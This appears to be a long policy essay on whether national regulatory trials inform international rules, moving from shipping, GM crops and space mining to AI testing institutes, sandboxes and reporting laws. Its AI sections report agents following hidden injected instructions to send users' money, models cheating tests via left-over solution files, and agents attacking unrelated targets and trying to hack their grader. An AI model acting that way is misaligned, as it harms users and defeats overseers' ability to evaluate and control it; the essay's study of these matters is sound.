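The EU extended its carbon price to large ships in 2024, covering all emissions on voyages between European ports and half of those on voyages to or from ports elsewhere. In April 2025 the IMO's environment committee approved a global alternative, the Net-Zero Framework, which would have set limits on ships' emissions per unit of fuel energy. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) describes two tiers of targets. Ships that missed them would have had to buy "remedial units", with the money going into a fund to help developing countries move to cleaner shipping.

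The committee approved the draft by 63 votes to 16. When it met in October 2025 to adopt the framework, it voted 57 to 49 to postpone the decision for a year. The votes are not strictly comparable, because a government may support a rule and still want more time. But the main change in the six months between the votes was political. Before the October meeting, the United States threatened supporters of the framework with visa restrictions, port fees and sanctions.

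The committee again failed to adopt the framework in early December 2026. *IMO Members Slow Walks Decarbonization to Frustration of Shipowners* (The Maritime Executive, 2026) reports that about 80 countries wanted to adopt it. The EU, China, Brazil and small island states supported it, while the United States, Saudi Arabia and other oil producers led the opposition. *IMO Defers Decarbonization Adoption With More Discussions Set for 2027* (The Maritime Executive, 2026), citing the *Financial Times*, reports that the American official responsible for shipping had again threatened sanctions on ships and cargo. The committee left with a three-page outline that would take effect in 2029 at the earliest. It would start with a single set of targets and also let companies comply by investing in their own projects.

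The EU's threat worked better in aviation partly because governments could avoid it at little cost. CORSIA requires airlines rather than governments to buy credits, and early on it required little of them. The shipping framework would have collected money from every large ship and paid it out through a central fund, which is close to an international tax. Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week as IMO Extends MEPC 85* (2026) reports that several delegations argued that compulsory contributions fall outside the treaty annex the framework would amend. By contrast, the MASS Code, which requires no payments from governments or companies, passed seven months earlier.

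The European charge also put pressure on the shipping industry, which could not vote at the IMO. A coalition of 107 shipping organisations called for a global framework as the December session opened, because the industry fears a patchwork of regional charges. Gao reports that the International Chamber of Shipping wants IMO rules to replace unilateral carbon prices. But an oil exporter loses more from a worldwide move to cleaner fuels than from a European charge on some voyages, so it has little reason to accept a global framework in exchange for an end to the European charge.

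The American position also differed. In 2016 the United States backed CORSIA, which protected its airlines from the European charge. Ten years later it opposed any compulsory carbon price on ships and was prepared to punish governments that supported one. Two years of European charges should have produced useful figures on costs and compliance, but these figures hardly seem to have featured in the dispute. A majority favoured the framework, but the refusal of the United States and the oil producers, along with fear of American retaliation, stopped them.

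### Genetically modified crops

The United States had by far the most experience with genetically modified crops when governments negotiated a treaty on trade in them. By 1999 its regulators had authorised several thousand field trials, and its farmers were growing the crops on almost 30 million hectares.

The first international text came before nearly all of this, in 1986, when the OECD published voluntary guidance on organisms altered by recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genetic material from different sources. The OECD advised countries to assess each organism case by case and to move in steps from the laboratory to the greenhouse, then to small field trials and finally to large ones. It also concluded that there was no scientific basis for laws aimed specifically at the technique. American field tests of engineered plants had only just begun, so the experts relied mainly on laboratory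 work, which had gone on under national safety guidelines for about ten years. Field trials therefore probably had less influence on the guidance than it had on later trials.

The Cartagena Protocol, adopted in January 2000, is a binding treaty on living modified organisms. The importing country must agree before the first shipment of seed or any other such organism meant for release into the environment, and it can refuse even if the possible harm is scientifically uncertain. The treaty's annex on risk assessment calls for case-by-case assessment, so some of the OECD's approach passed into the treaty's text, but the American conclusion that the crops needed no special law did not.

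Governments disagreed partly about what the trials proved. The exporters pointed to thousands of trials without serious harm. Critics replied that a small, isolated plot, often destroyed before its seeds could spread, provides little evidence of what happens when farmers plant a crop across a whole region. In 1999 a laboratory study found that monarch caterpillars grew more slowly and died more often when they ate leaves dusted with pollen from insect-resistant maize. Larger studies later found that the risk in the field was very small, but most of the first trials had not been designed to look for it. American trials also provide little evidence about genes spreading in Mexico, because most American maize grows far from any wild relative, whereas Mexican maize grows near teosinte, the wild plant from which farmers first bred it.

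They also disagreed about what mattered. Many developing countries worried about small farmers and dependence on foreign seed companies, and the treaty lets importers take certain social and economic effects into account. More trials of the same kind could not have resolved those concerns. EU governments approved no new modified crops between 1998 and 2004, even though the EU's scientific committees had given favourable opinions on several.

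Evidence counted for more under the World Trade Organization's agreement on food and plant safety measures, which requires countries to base those measures on a risk assessment. After the United States, Canada and Argentina complained, a WTO panel ruled in 2006 that the EU had unduly delayed approvals of genetically modified crops and that several national bans lacked a proper assessment. The panel did not rule on whether the crops were safe. The same trial results can therefore be strong evidence in one forum and weak evidence in another, depending on which side has to prove its case.

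The Cartagena negotiations first collapsed in February 1999, when six exporting countries, including the United States, rejected the draft. In the final deal, importers got the right to refuse seed under uncertainty. Exporters got a much lighter procedure for grain meant for food, animal feed or processing, which made up most of the trade. The United States had to bargain through its allies because it was not a party to the parent treaty and could not vote. The negotiators responded to the importers' numbers and control of their own markets, and to the value of the grain trade.

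### Mining in space

The law on space resources is the simplest case, since nobody had mined anything and there were no results to learn from. In November 2015 the United States passed a law that lets its citizens own, use and sell resources they obtain from asteroids and other bodies in space. Luxembourg, which wanted to attract the industry, passed a similar law in 2017, and the United Arab Emirates and Japan followed. The legal position kept spreading even though the two best-known American asteroid mining companies ran short of money and new owners with other plans bought them in 2018 and 2019.

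The main obstacle was the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which bars nations from appropriating outer space by claiming sovereignty, by use or occupation, or by any other means. Supporters of the new laws compare space to the high seas, which nobody owns, though a fishing crew owns its catch. Opponents compare it to the deep seabed, where an international authority controls mining on behalf of everyone. A successful mining trial would not settle which comparison to adopt, because the disagreement is about how to read the treaty and who should benefit.

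In October 2020 eight countries, including the United States, Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan, signed the Artemis Accords, a set of non-binding principles for exploring the Moon. One principle is that extracting resources is not in itself national appropriation. More than 50 countries had signed by 2025, though Russia and China had not. Under the general law of treaties, the parties' later practice counts in interpreting a treaty if it shows that they agree on its meaning. Each new signature therefore strengthens the American reading, although countries that object can still say there is no such agreement.

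Trials could still inform a smaller part of the Accords. Signatories may announce "safety zones" around their operations, and the size of a zone is supposed to depend on scientific and engineering principles. Measurements of how far a lander's exhaust throws dust would help signatories set that size.

The signatories signed because they wanted to join an American-led programme to return to the Moon, and NASA expected its partners to accept the principles. A few also wanted their own mining industries.

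### How to tell leverage from learning

In these disputes, supporters of a national regime could claim that it had proved itself. Some signs help to check such a claim:

| Sign | If states learned | If states yielded to leverage |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Support changes after results come out | Support changes after a threat, an offer or a deadline |
| Who cites the results | Former opponents and neutral states cite them, failures included | Mostly the sponsor cites them, and it cites the successes |
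| States without a stake in the technology | They change their view too | They change only if they gain or lose something else |
| After the pressure ends | The rule survives | States weaken or abandon the rule |

Timing is the easiest sign to check, but it can mislead. The results of the US sulphur trading programme were public before Kyoto, and the EU dropped its opposition to trading on the last night of the talks, which looks like the result of American leverage. By mid-1998, however, the European Commission was proposing its own trading scheme, and the EU continued with it even after the United States rejected the Kyoto Protocol in 2001 and American pressure ended. The EU adopted its trading law in 2003 and opened the market in 2005.

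Learning accounts for part of this change. Skjærseth and Wettestad describe how economists replaced many officials in the Commission's climate unit soon after Kyoto, and how an economic analysis then predicted large savings from trading. Chan and colleagues add that the American sulphur scheme influenced the European design. But the EU also had new interests. It now had a binding target to meet. A proposed energy tax had stalled because it needed unanimous support, whereas a trading law could pass by qualified majority. Cass (2005) emphasises politics in *Norm Entrapment and Preference Change*, arguing that the EU came to present trading as a way to save the protocol without the United States.

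A clause won through bargaining power can give states a reason to study the evidence afterwards. The EU called the first three years of its carbon market, 2005 to 2007, a pilot phase, and in 2008 the Commission proposed changes based on that experience.

A change of position by a state without a stake is the most convincing sign that evidence mattered, but such states are rare. Saudi Arabia belonged to the 1979 Moon Agreement, which treats lunar resources as the common heritage of mankind. It signed the Artemis Accords in 2022 and announced its withdrawal from the Moon Agreement in January 2023. No lunar mining had taken place that could have persuaded it to switch. It also had a stake despite having no mining industry, because it was expanding its own space programme in partnership with the United States.

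## What evidence do national AI regimes produce, and who receives it?

By late 2026, governments had published test results for dozens of AI models but little about how AI laws work in practice. Most of those laws are new, and some have not taken effect. Someone drafting common AI rules could therefore learn a good deal about what models can do but much less about which legal duties change companies' behavior.

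### Evidence about models and evidence about rules

Evidence about models consists of test results, such as how often a model breaks into a simulated network or helps a user commit fraud. Evidence about rules shows whether a legal duty changed anyone's conduct and what it cost.

To judge a national rule that requires AI developers to report serious incidents within 15 days, evaluators would need to know how many incidents developers disclosed before the rule, how many they still leave out, and how much staff time a report takes. Model tests can't provide this information. A rise in reports from ten in the first year to twenty in the second could mean that incidents doubled or that companies became better at reporting them.

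A government institute that only tests models is not running a pilot regime, because it does not decide whether anyone may sell them. Its measurements could still inform an international text, as Japan's measurements of ordinary drivers informed the UN rule on automated lane keeping.

There is far more evidence about models than about rules. Britain's AI Security Institute studied more than 30 advanced systems in its first two years, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The best-known figures on rules are forecasts of compliance costs. In its 2021 proposal for the EU's AI Act, the European Commission estimated that complying would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth about €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. Nobody can yet check these estimates against experience, because the EU has postponed the relevant duties until December 2027 at the earliest.

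### Britain's tests of AI models

The AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, is a research body inside the British government. It tests advanced models, often before release, under voluntary agreements with their developers.

On 1 December 2026 the AI Security Institute published *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which reports a test of whether models could break into a simulated company network by themselves. The network had been through a security design review and had no deliberately planted way in. The institute ran three OpenAI models against it with their cyber safeguards switched off. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

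All twelve runs succeeded, so the true success rate on this network is probably at least 78%. But the network had no staff defending it, and the institute acknowledges in its blog post that a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The result is therefore strong evidence of what the models can do without safeguards, but weaker evidence of what an ordinary user could do to a well-defended company.

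The results reached British officials quickly, and by the next day the National Cyber Security Centre had told organisations to reassess their resilience. Foreign governments could read the same paper, but the institute had no duty to send it to them and they had no duty to respond.

### Singapore's tests of AI products

Singapore has concentrated on products built with AI models, such as a hospital's chatbot. According to the OECD's *Why AI Sandboxes matter for responsible innovation and public trust*, Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot paired 17 companies and other organisations from nine countries with 16 specialist testers from the United States, Britain and Europe. One chatbot handled questions safely in English but leaked confidential information when a tester asked in Mandarin.

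In July 2025 Singapore turned the pilot into a continuing sandbox. Testers look for invented answers, undesirable content, data leaks and vulnerability to hostile instructions, and officials use the findings in their guidance. The evidence is still mostly about products, although it comes closer to real use than the British test did. The organisation that runs the product gets the detailed results. Other governments learn what Singapore chooses to publish, though foreign participants can informally tell them more.

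### Reporting laws in American states

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has applied since January 2026 to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have heavier duties. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and summarise their risk assessments when they release a new model.

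Covered developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. The term includes losing control of a model, if this kills or injures someone, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer outside a test. If the incident creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours.

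The frameworks are public, but the incident reports are not. From January 2027 the office must publish an annual summary with anonymous, combined figures. State officials may pass individual reports to the legislature, the governor, other state agencies and the federal government. The law does not list foreign governments or international bodies among the recipients.

New York's RAISE Act imposes duties similar to California's from January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, a shorter deadline than California's. The same few developers operate in both states and will probably work to the shorter deadline everywhere, which would make it hard to compare the effects of the two deadlines. The effect of the published frameworks is also hard to isolate, because several of these companies had adopted frameworks voluntarily before California required them.

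### The EU's AI sandboxes

Article 57 of the EU's AI Act is the strongest attempt to turn national AI trials into shared evidence. It requires each member state to have at least one AI regulatory sandbox, alone or jointly with others. A company agrees on a plan with the authority, which supervises the testing and advises on how to meet the Act. The company stays liable for harm to others, but the authority may not fine it for breaking the Act if it follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith.

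At the end, the authority writes an exit report on what the company did and what both sides learned. Officials who later check whether the product meets the Act must take this report into account in the product's favour. The European Commission may see the report only if the company agrees, and the public may see it only if both the company and the authority agree.

Authorities must also report every year to the Commission's AI Office and to the board of national regulators, starting a year after the sandbox opens. The reports cover incidents, lessons learned and, where relevant, possible changes to the Act. Authorities must publish them, at least in summary. This duty to share evidence across borders applies only within the EU.

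So far there has been little to report. According to Shaping Tomorrow's *The Empty Sandbox* (2026), which cites the European Parliament's research service, only Spain had a working sandbox in August 2025. Five countries were setting one up, four had said they intended to, and sixteen had announced no plans. Spain's sandbox had admitted 12 high-risk systems.

National authorities originally had until 2 August 2026 to set up their sandboxes. Amendments to the Act, which the Commission proposed in November 2025 and which took effect in July 2026, moved the deadline to 2 August 2027 (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). The AI Office may also set up a sandbox for the whole EU, according to the European Parliament's summary. A country that opens its sandbox on the deadline will owe its first annual report in August 2028.

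The amendments also relaxed some of the Act's duties. For example, companies that provide or use AI must still take measures to improve their staff's understanding of it, but no longer have to ensure that this understanding reaches a "sufficient level". The EU made these changes before most of the sandboxes meant to supply evidence for revising the Act had opened.

In December 2025, Spain's AI supervision agency published guides to complying with the EU AI Act, based on its sandbox pilot. The guides record which of the Act's duties companies had trouble understanding, but they cannot show how companies behave once a regulator can fine them for breaching those duties.

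| Source | What it measures | Who sees the results | Duty to send them abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain's AI Security Institute | What models can do in tests | The government, usually the developer, and the public when the institute publishes | None |
| Singapore's pilot and sandbox | How AI products behave in particular uses | The organisation tested, its testers and officials, with general lessons published | None |
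| California's reporting law | Companies' safety plans and serious incidents | The public for plans, state officials for incidents, with combined figures from 2027 | None |
| EU sandboxes | How a system can meet the AI Act | The national authority, the Commission if the company agrees, and the public in annual reports | Annual reports to EU bodies only |

### Sandboxes where there is no general AI law

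*Regulatory Sandboxes for AI in the Majority World* argues from six cases (Brazil, Colombia, Mauritius, Mexico, Rwanda and Thailand) that AI sandboxes may teach regulators more in countries without an AI law. In the EU, a sandbox mainly tests how companies can meet rules already set in law. A government without such rules can try several readings of existing law, or several conditions, before choosing one. Its regulators also tend to know much less about the technology than the companies do, so they learn more from watching a system in use.

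The best example is Colombia, whose data protection authority used a sandbox to explore how developers could build privacy into AI systems from the start. In 2024 the country issued its first official guidance on data protection and AI, asking for stronger anonymisation and detailed records of how developers design a system. According to the article, the sandbox made the guidance easier to produce.

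The other cases are weaker evidence. Thailand has specified what participants must report, and Rwanda expects the lessons from its sandbox to help it introduce AI rules, but these are features of the sandboxes' design, not results. The article relies on official documents, and some of the six sandboxes were still plans. It shows that the governments wanted to learn, but it names a finished rule only for Colombia.

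Experience can still pass between such countries without a formal channel, through the expertise route. The British embassy in Mexico held round tables on AI with Mexican legislators and regulators, and a British government fund paid for a report on sandboxes. Britain's stated aims for the fund include strengthening its own position in technology.

The main objection is that other governments can use very little of what a sandbox regulator learns. Brazil's data protection authority acknowledges that companies often withhold important information from regulators to protect trade secrets. Foreign officials are likely to see even less.

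Letting companies choose whether to apply also weakens the evidence, as it did in fintech sandboxes. A developer of the most powerful models, for example, gains little from a sandbox meant for small firms. Stricter conditions do not solve the problem, because South Korea found that strict safety requirements can deter participants, especially small companies.

Another difficulty is that the models keep changing. If a sandbox had tested a network security tool against GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the tool withstood it, that finding would have been out of date as soon as companies could buy GPT-6 Astra. An AI company may also replace the model inside its product several times a year, whereas a gene therapy stays the same while regulators study it.

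Some lessons last. The Singapore chatbot's leak, for example, is a reason to test any chatbot in every language its users speak, whichever model it runs on. Regulators can also share the questions they put to companies without revealing the answers. But the OECD reports that South Korea, which has long experience of regulatory experiments, still finds it hard to turn sandbox results into better regulation. The OECD also lists changes to laws and standards among the effects that governments should monitor.

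### Joint tests by government institutes

The main channel for sharing evidence about models is a network of government AI institutes, set up in November 2024. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. In late 2025 it changed its name from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It has published three joint exercises, all mainly about testing methods.

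The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) reports that American, British and Singaporean teams got different scores when they ran the same public tests on the same model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. On school mathematics problems, Singapore's team first measured 89.9% and the American team 96.4%. The teams compared their code and found that they had set different limits on answer length and had extracted the final answer in different ways. After corrections, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

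The disagreement on a reading test came from deliberate choices about how to instruct the model:

| Team | Instructions to the model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | Basic, with no worked examples | 73.3% |
| Singapore | Basic, with four worked examples | 77.5% |
| United States | Detailed, with step-by-step reasoning | 82.7% |

The British and American teams put their margins of error at less than half a point, so chance cannot explain the gap between their scores. If an international rule had required a score of 80%, the model would have passed the American test and failed the British one. Countries would therefore need to agree on a test procedure before they could apply a common threshold.

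The second exercise, in early 2025, covered cybersecurity and whether models refuse harmful requests in different languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) analyzes each language separately, including Kiswahili, Telugu and Farsi. Singapore ran the language tests, and members with speakers of the languages judged the answers.

The third, published in July 2025, dealt with AI agents, which use tools such as email to carry out tasks. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes 156 tasks on fraud and leaks of private information, in each of nine languages. Some tasks were openly criminal. Others were harmless but contained a hidden instruction, for example to send the user's money to a stranger. An agent passed if it refused the harm and still handled the harmless tasks properly. On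 average, the two models passed about 46% and 23% of the time.

The better model passed 57% of the tasks in English and 47% in Farsi, but with only 156 tasks in each language, chance alone could produce a gap of about that size. Canada's team, which analysed the Farsi results, found that in some tasks the models were safer in Farsi because they were worse at following the hidden instructions, so a regulator who saw only the scores would have drawn the wrong conclusion. The team expects the models to become less safe in Farsi as their command of the language improves.

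The exercise also tested whether two other models could do the judging. One disagreed with human raters on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. The judging models were generally more lenient than the human raters, and least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

A separate part, led by Britain with the EU's AI Office and Australia, tested two further models on hacking puzzles. Doubling the amount of text the agents could process brought almost no extra successes. Faults in the test environment may have caused some failures, since signs of them appeared in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. The report's detailed results show one model getting worse as testers made its output more random, but its summary says it was the other model.

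These results are useful to testers, but the network identified the agents it tested only as Model A, Model B and so on. A regulator could not have used the scores to act against a particular product.

Members also had unequal roles. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines what each institute did and reports that the leaders of each exercise also ran the models. Kenya designed new fraud tasks for the third exercise, but the published records do not show it running a model in any exercise. They do not show Canada running one either, so national income does not fully explain the difference. A country that only contributes tasks and translations receives results that it may be unable to reproduce. Adan and colleagues found no joint exercise published after the third, which the United States did not join.

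### The network's first agreed guidance

*Best Practice* (2026), which the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed in July 2026, is the clearest place to look for a national result that shaped an international text. It offers voluntary advice to independent organisations that test models using automatic scoring, covering how to choose a test, set it up, run it and look for errors.

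Much of the network's guidance came from existing national texts. NIST, the American standards agency, had published its own draft, NIST AI 800-2, for comment until 31 March 2026. The guidance refers readers to that draft about ten times and takes its three principles for designing a test from it. American officials had also hosted the network's discussions in San Diego in December 2025. In February, NIST (2026) said that the consensus reached there reflected many of its own institute's efforts, and that the institute would continue to "advocate for U.S. interests". Singapore and Britain supplied parts of the guidance too. On automatic scoring, for instance, it refers readers to Singapore's kit for testers.

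One recommendation in the guidance probably rests on national results. The guidance warns that models may cheat, for example by looking up the answers online or finding a solution file that someone left in the test environment. It advises testers to cut off internet access where they can and to search the records for cheating. For detail, it links to earlier work by the American institute on cheating by AI agents in tests, which the network used. The guidance does not record what an earlier draft contained, so there is no proof that the advice would have been different without the American work, and several members may have met the same problem.

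The members now also recommend checking a sample of automatic scores against human judgement. This advice may have come from the joint exercises, where they found that judging models often disagreed with people. But the guidance does not cite the exercises for it, and the advice could also have come from the American draft or general good practice.

The network's experience also shows how quickly results about models can become outdated. In its 2025 exercise, a larger budget hardly helped agents solve hacking puzzles, though Seah and colleagues cautioned that this might not hold for more capable models. The 2026 guidance links to later British work showing that larger budgets raise success rates.

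All this evidence is about how to test a model, not what a law should require. The guidance also leaves out tests of agents, so it doesn't fully cover tests like the British one of December 2026. According to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the members plan to work on agents next.

When the members met in Seoul in July, they had not yet settled how much testers should publish. Canada's institute argues that testers should state the purpose and method of every test but withhold details that could help an attacker, such as test questions about biological weapons. This is sensible, but other governments would have to take the most alarming results partly on trust. The French institute suggests that testers begin by asking whose decision a test will inform and which results would change it. If testers put these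 questions to the people drafting an international rule, the results would be more likely to help them.

### Reports, dialogues and a treaty

The best-known international summary of evidence on AI is the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned after a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain. More than 100 experts, led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, published editions in January 2025 and February 2026. Britain's AI Security Institute has provided the secretariat. Governments that have no such institute can learn about national test results through the report. By design, the report makes no policy recommendations, so it contains no provisions that could be based on those results.

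In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel on AI and a forum for governments, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's task is to summarise existing research every year without prescribing policy. Its founding resolution does not require governments to submit results from their own regimes, so the panel can use a paper that Britain has published but has no right to an EU exit report or a Californian incident report.

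The OECD collects evidence directly from companies through a reporting framework. Developers of advanced AI answer the same questions about how they apply the voluntary code of conduct that the G7 countries agreed on in 2023, and the OECD publishes the answers, so readers can compare companies across countries. But the companies describe their own practices, and nobody measures whether the code changed them.

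The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, a binding treaty, opened for signature in September 2024. Article 13 calls on the treaty's parties to enable, as appropriate, supervised environments for testing AI, known as sandboxes. The article endorses sandboxes, but their results probably had little influence on it. Negotiators finished the text in early 2024, when few AI sandboxes had produced results and the EU had just agreed to a similar provision in its own law.

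The treaty requires each party to report to the other parties, within two years of joining and periodically after that, on what it has done to apply the treaty to public authorities and private companies. This duty covers activities and does not mention results, so a government could meet it by listing the laws it has passed.

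## Should countries test AI rules at home before they agree on common ones?

Whether a country can safely test an AI rule before others agree on one depends mostly on who would be harmed if the rule is bad. A hospital tool that misjudges patients harms people in the hospitals that use it, so a national trial can find the mistakes while keeping the harm tolerable. A model that can break into computer networks can harm people in any country, including those with much stricter rules. Governments can therefore test rules for many AI products at home, but for the most powerful models they need some agreement from the start, at least on how to test the models and whom to tell about failures.

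### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) explains why governments struggle to decide when to regulate a new technology. Early on, they can change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, companies and customers depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. For example, refineries and engine makers had adapted to leaded petrol long before governments acted on its harm to health, and removing it took decades.

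Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of that time were too weak to act on their own, which left researchers with little to study. He calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". In his view, then, waiting has eased the shortage of knowledge. Waiting has also made steering harder, as Collingridge would expect, because Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026 and a slower schedule now costs its investors money. Amodei is not an impartial judge of what a pause in 2023 would have achieved, since he has a reason to defend the years in which his company kept building.

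Collingridge advised governments to prefer choices that they can easily correct later. A national rule is easier to correct than a treaty, which favours starting at home. But nobody can recall a dangerous model once thousands of people have downloaded it, and that is a reason to have a rule in force everywhere before the release.

### Trying rules at home first

The classic argument for local trials comes from the American judge Louis Brandeis, who wrote in 1932 that a single state could act as a laboratory for new policies without risk to the rest of the country. People who apply this to nations argue that a bad rule then affects only the country that adopted it. If a country makes AI developers report incidents within 24 hours and receives too many useless reports, its parliament can lengthen the deadline, whereas dozens of governments would have to agree to change a deadline set by treaty.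 A premature treaty can also prevent countries from gathering the evidence needed to improve it. The Oviedo Convention, for example, bars its members from trials of heritable genetic changes.

The United States acts on its own, though not mainly to learn. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that six companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House in September 2026 on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to give it legal force. At the UN General Assembly, President Trump said he would resist attempts to rein in what he called "super intelligence". Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments* attributes American wariness to fear of losing ground to Asian rivals. The accord could still serve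 as a trial if someone recorded what the audits found and what they cost, and shared the results with other governments.

### Agreeing first

Some people want countries to agree on common rules before testing them at home, because the harms of AI cross borders. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) states that no country, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone.

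They also expect a strict country to lose business to a lax one. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies wrote in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down by itself. Anthropic's own conduct supports this view. Amodei recommends that companies wait 60 to 90 days before they use a new model to help build the next one, but Anthropic has adopted only a 14-day wait. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) links the difference to the pressure on AI companies to keep pace and satisfy investors.

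The company might hesitate because waiting could shrink its lead. Suppose it is 90 days ahead of its nearest rival and waits 90 days while the rival does not wait. If the new model is much better at research than the old one, the company could lose most of its lead. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Amodei called a six-week delay in training "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

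Amodei argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that competition can also raise standards. He writes that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices persuaded them, and that those companies then take more interest in the practice. This is plausible for practices that place little burden on a company. The 14-day wait suggests that the effect is weaker when safety would make a company lose its lead.

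Another argument for agreeing first is that early national rules become hard to change, but it is weaker than the argument about competition because common rules are hard to change too. Companies design products around national rules, officials learn to defend them, and each country wants its own version in later negotiations. But changing a common rule takes the consent of more governments. European drone regulators, for instance, put off improvements to SORA to stay close to the shared text.

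### A voluntary code with a deadline

As a compromise, governments can test rules at home while they work on common ones. They agree on a short voluntary code, apply it through their own laws, and report results in a common form for a fixed period. Negotiators then use the reports to write a binding text by an agreed date. The International Maritime Organization plans to do this for autonomous ships through its experience-building phase.

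This order would make results easier to compare than those of separate national trials. Callander and Harstad found that, under some conditions, the prospect of a common rule may also lead governments to run more useful trials.

Countries and companies with the most to gain from lax rules can stay out of a voluntary code. The deadline may also pass before much evidence is available, as will probably happen with ships. And a government under pressure to legislate can point to the voluntary code as a reason to wait.

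### Two AI systems, four questions

Four questions help countries decide whether to test rules at home or agree on common ones first for a particular use of AI: can one country contain a failure, can it undo the failure, will anyone notice in time, and how fast is the technology changing? The table applies these questions to a tool that ranks emergency patients by urgency and to a frontier model, one of the most advanced at the time, that can attack computer networks.

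| Question | Tool that sorts patients | Model that can attack networks |
|---|---|---|
| Can one country contain a failure? | Yes, if it limits which hospitals use the tool | No, an attacker can reach networks in any country |
| Can it undo a failure? | Hospitals can return to nurses' judgement the same day | A company can withdraw a model it hosts, but nobody can recall downloaded copies |
| Will anyone notice in time? | Yes, if hospitals check what happened to patients | Tests can reveal the ability, but attackers hide its use |
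| How fast is it changing? | Regulators can require hospitals to keep one version during a trial | A rival or a successor may arrive within months |

A national trial suits the hospital tool well. Suppose nurses wrongly tell 3% of seriously ill patients to wait, and the tool wrongly tells 5%. A trial would need about 1,500 seriously ill patients sorted by nurses and 1,500 sorted by the tool to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. One hospital that sees 20 such patients a day would need five months, while ten such hospitals would need about two weeks. The tool would wrongly delay about 30 more patients than the nurses. Hospitals could avoid these extra delays by letting the tool rank patients in the background while nurses make the decisions.

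The result would not apply fully in other countries. A tool that works in Denmark might fail in a country where malaria is common, because patients with a fever there should be asked different questions. Other countries would need the trial's data and a smaller trial of their own, but they would not need a treaty first.

An AI model that can attack computer networks can cause harm outside a trial even while it is still being developed. Amodei describes an incident in which a group of OpenAI's agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack into the system that was grading them. The incident involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Legal limits on where a company may sell such a model would not have prevented it. The incident also warned the industry while hurting nobody and doing little damage, which is what trials are supposed to do. Amodei fears that within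 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet.

Only a few governments can easily undo the release of an AI model. In June 2026 the United States took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then restricted OpenAI's, according to *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* (Parekh, 2026). It could do this because the companies are American. Most countries have no frontier developer to regulate. They can block a foreign model from their own market, but people elsewhere can still use it to attack them.

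Britain's AI Security Institute has shown that tests can measure a model's hacking ability before much harm occurs. It is harder to measure how people use that ability afterwards. In late November 2026 attackers struck Britain's Department for Work and Pensions. According to the Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the government suspected from the speed and nature of the attack that AI tools had made it possible, but was still investigating. If investigators cannot tell which model an attacker used, a country running a trial cannot count the harm done by the model it approved, so a lack of recorded harm would prove very little.

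Many systems fall between these examples. A chatbot that gives tax advice is close to the hospital tool, while a model that helps to design viruses is close to the network attacker because an infection can cross borders. The answer for a given system can also change. If the hospital tool's maker sells it in forty countries before the first trial ends, a fault could affect patients in all of them.

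### Fourteen years and ninety days

The IMO began to review its treaties for autonomous ships in 2018 and plans for the binding code to take effect in 2032. If AI companies produced a new generation of models every six months, they would produce 28 generations in those 14 years.

Other bodies are quicker. ICAO takes about two years to adopt a standard, which would span four generations of AI models. The government AI institutes took about seven months to turn their San Diego consensus into finished testing guidance, but the guidance is voluntary, and only ten members had to agree.

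In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei describes political institutions as slow, but the 90-day wait he proposes would not solve this problem. A company can keep working with its older models while it waits, so the wait may delay its next model by much less than 90 days. Even a full 90-day delay would be long enough to test a model but not to negotiate a treaty.

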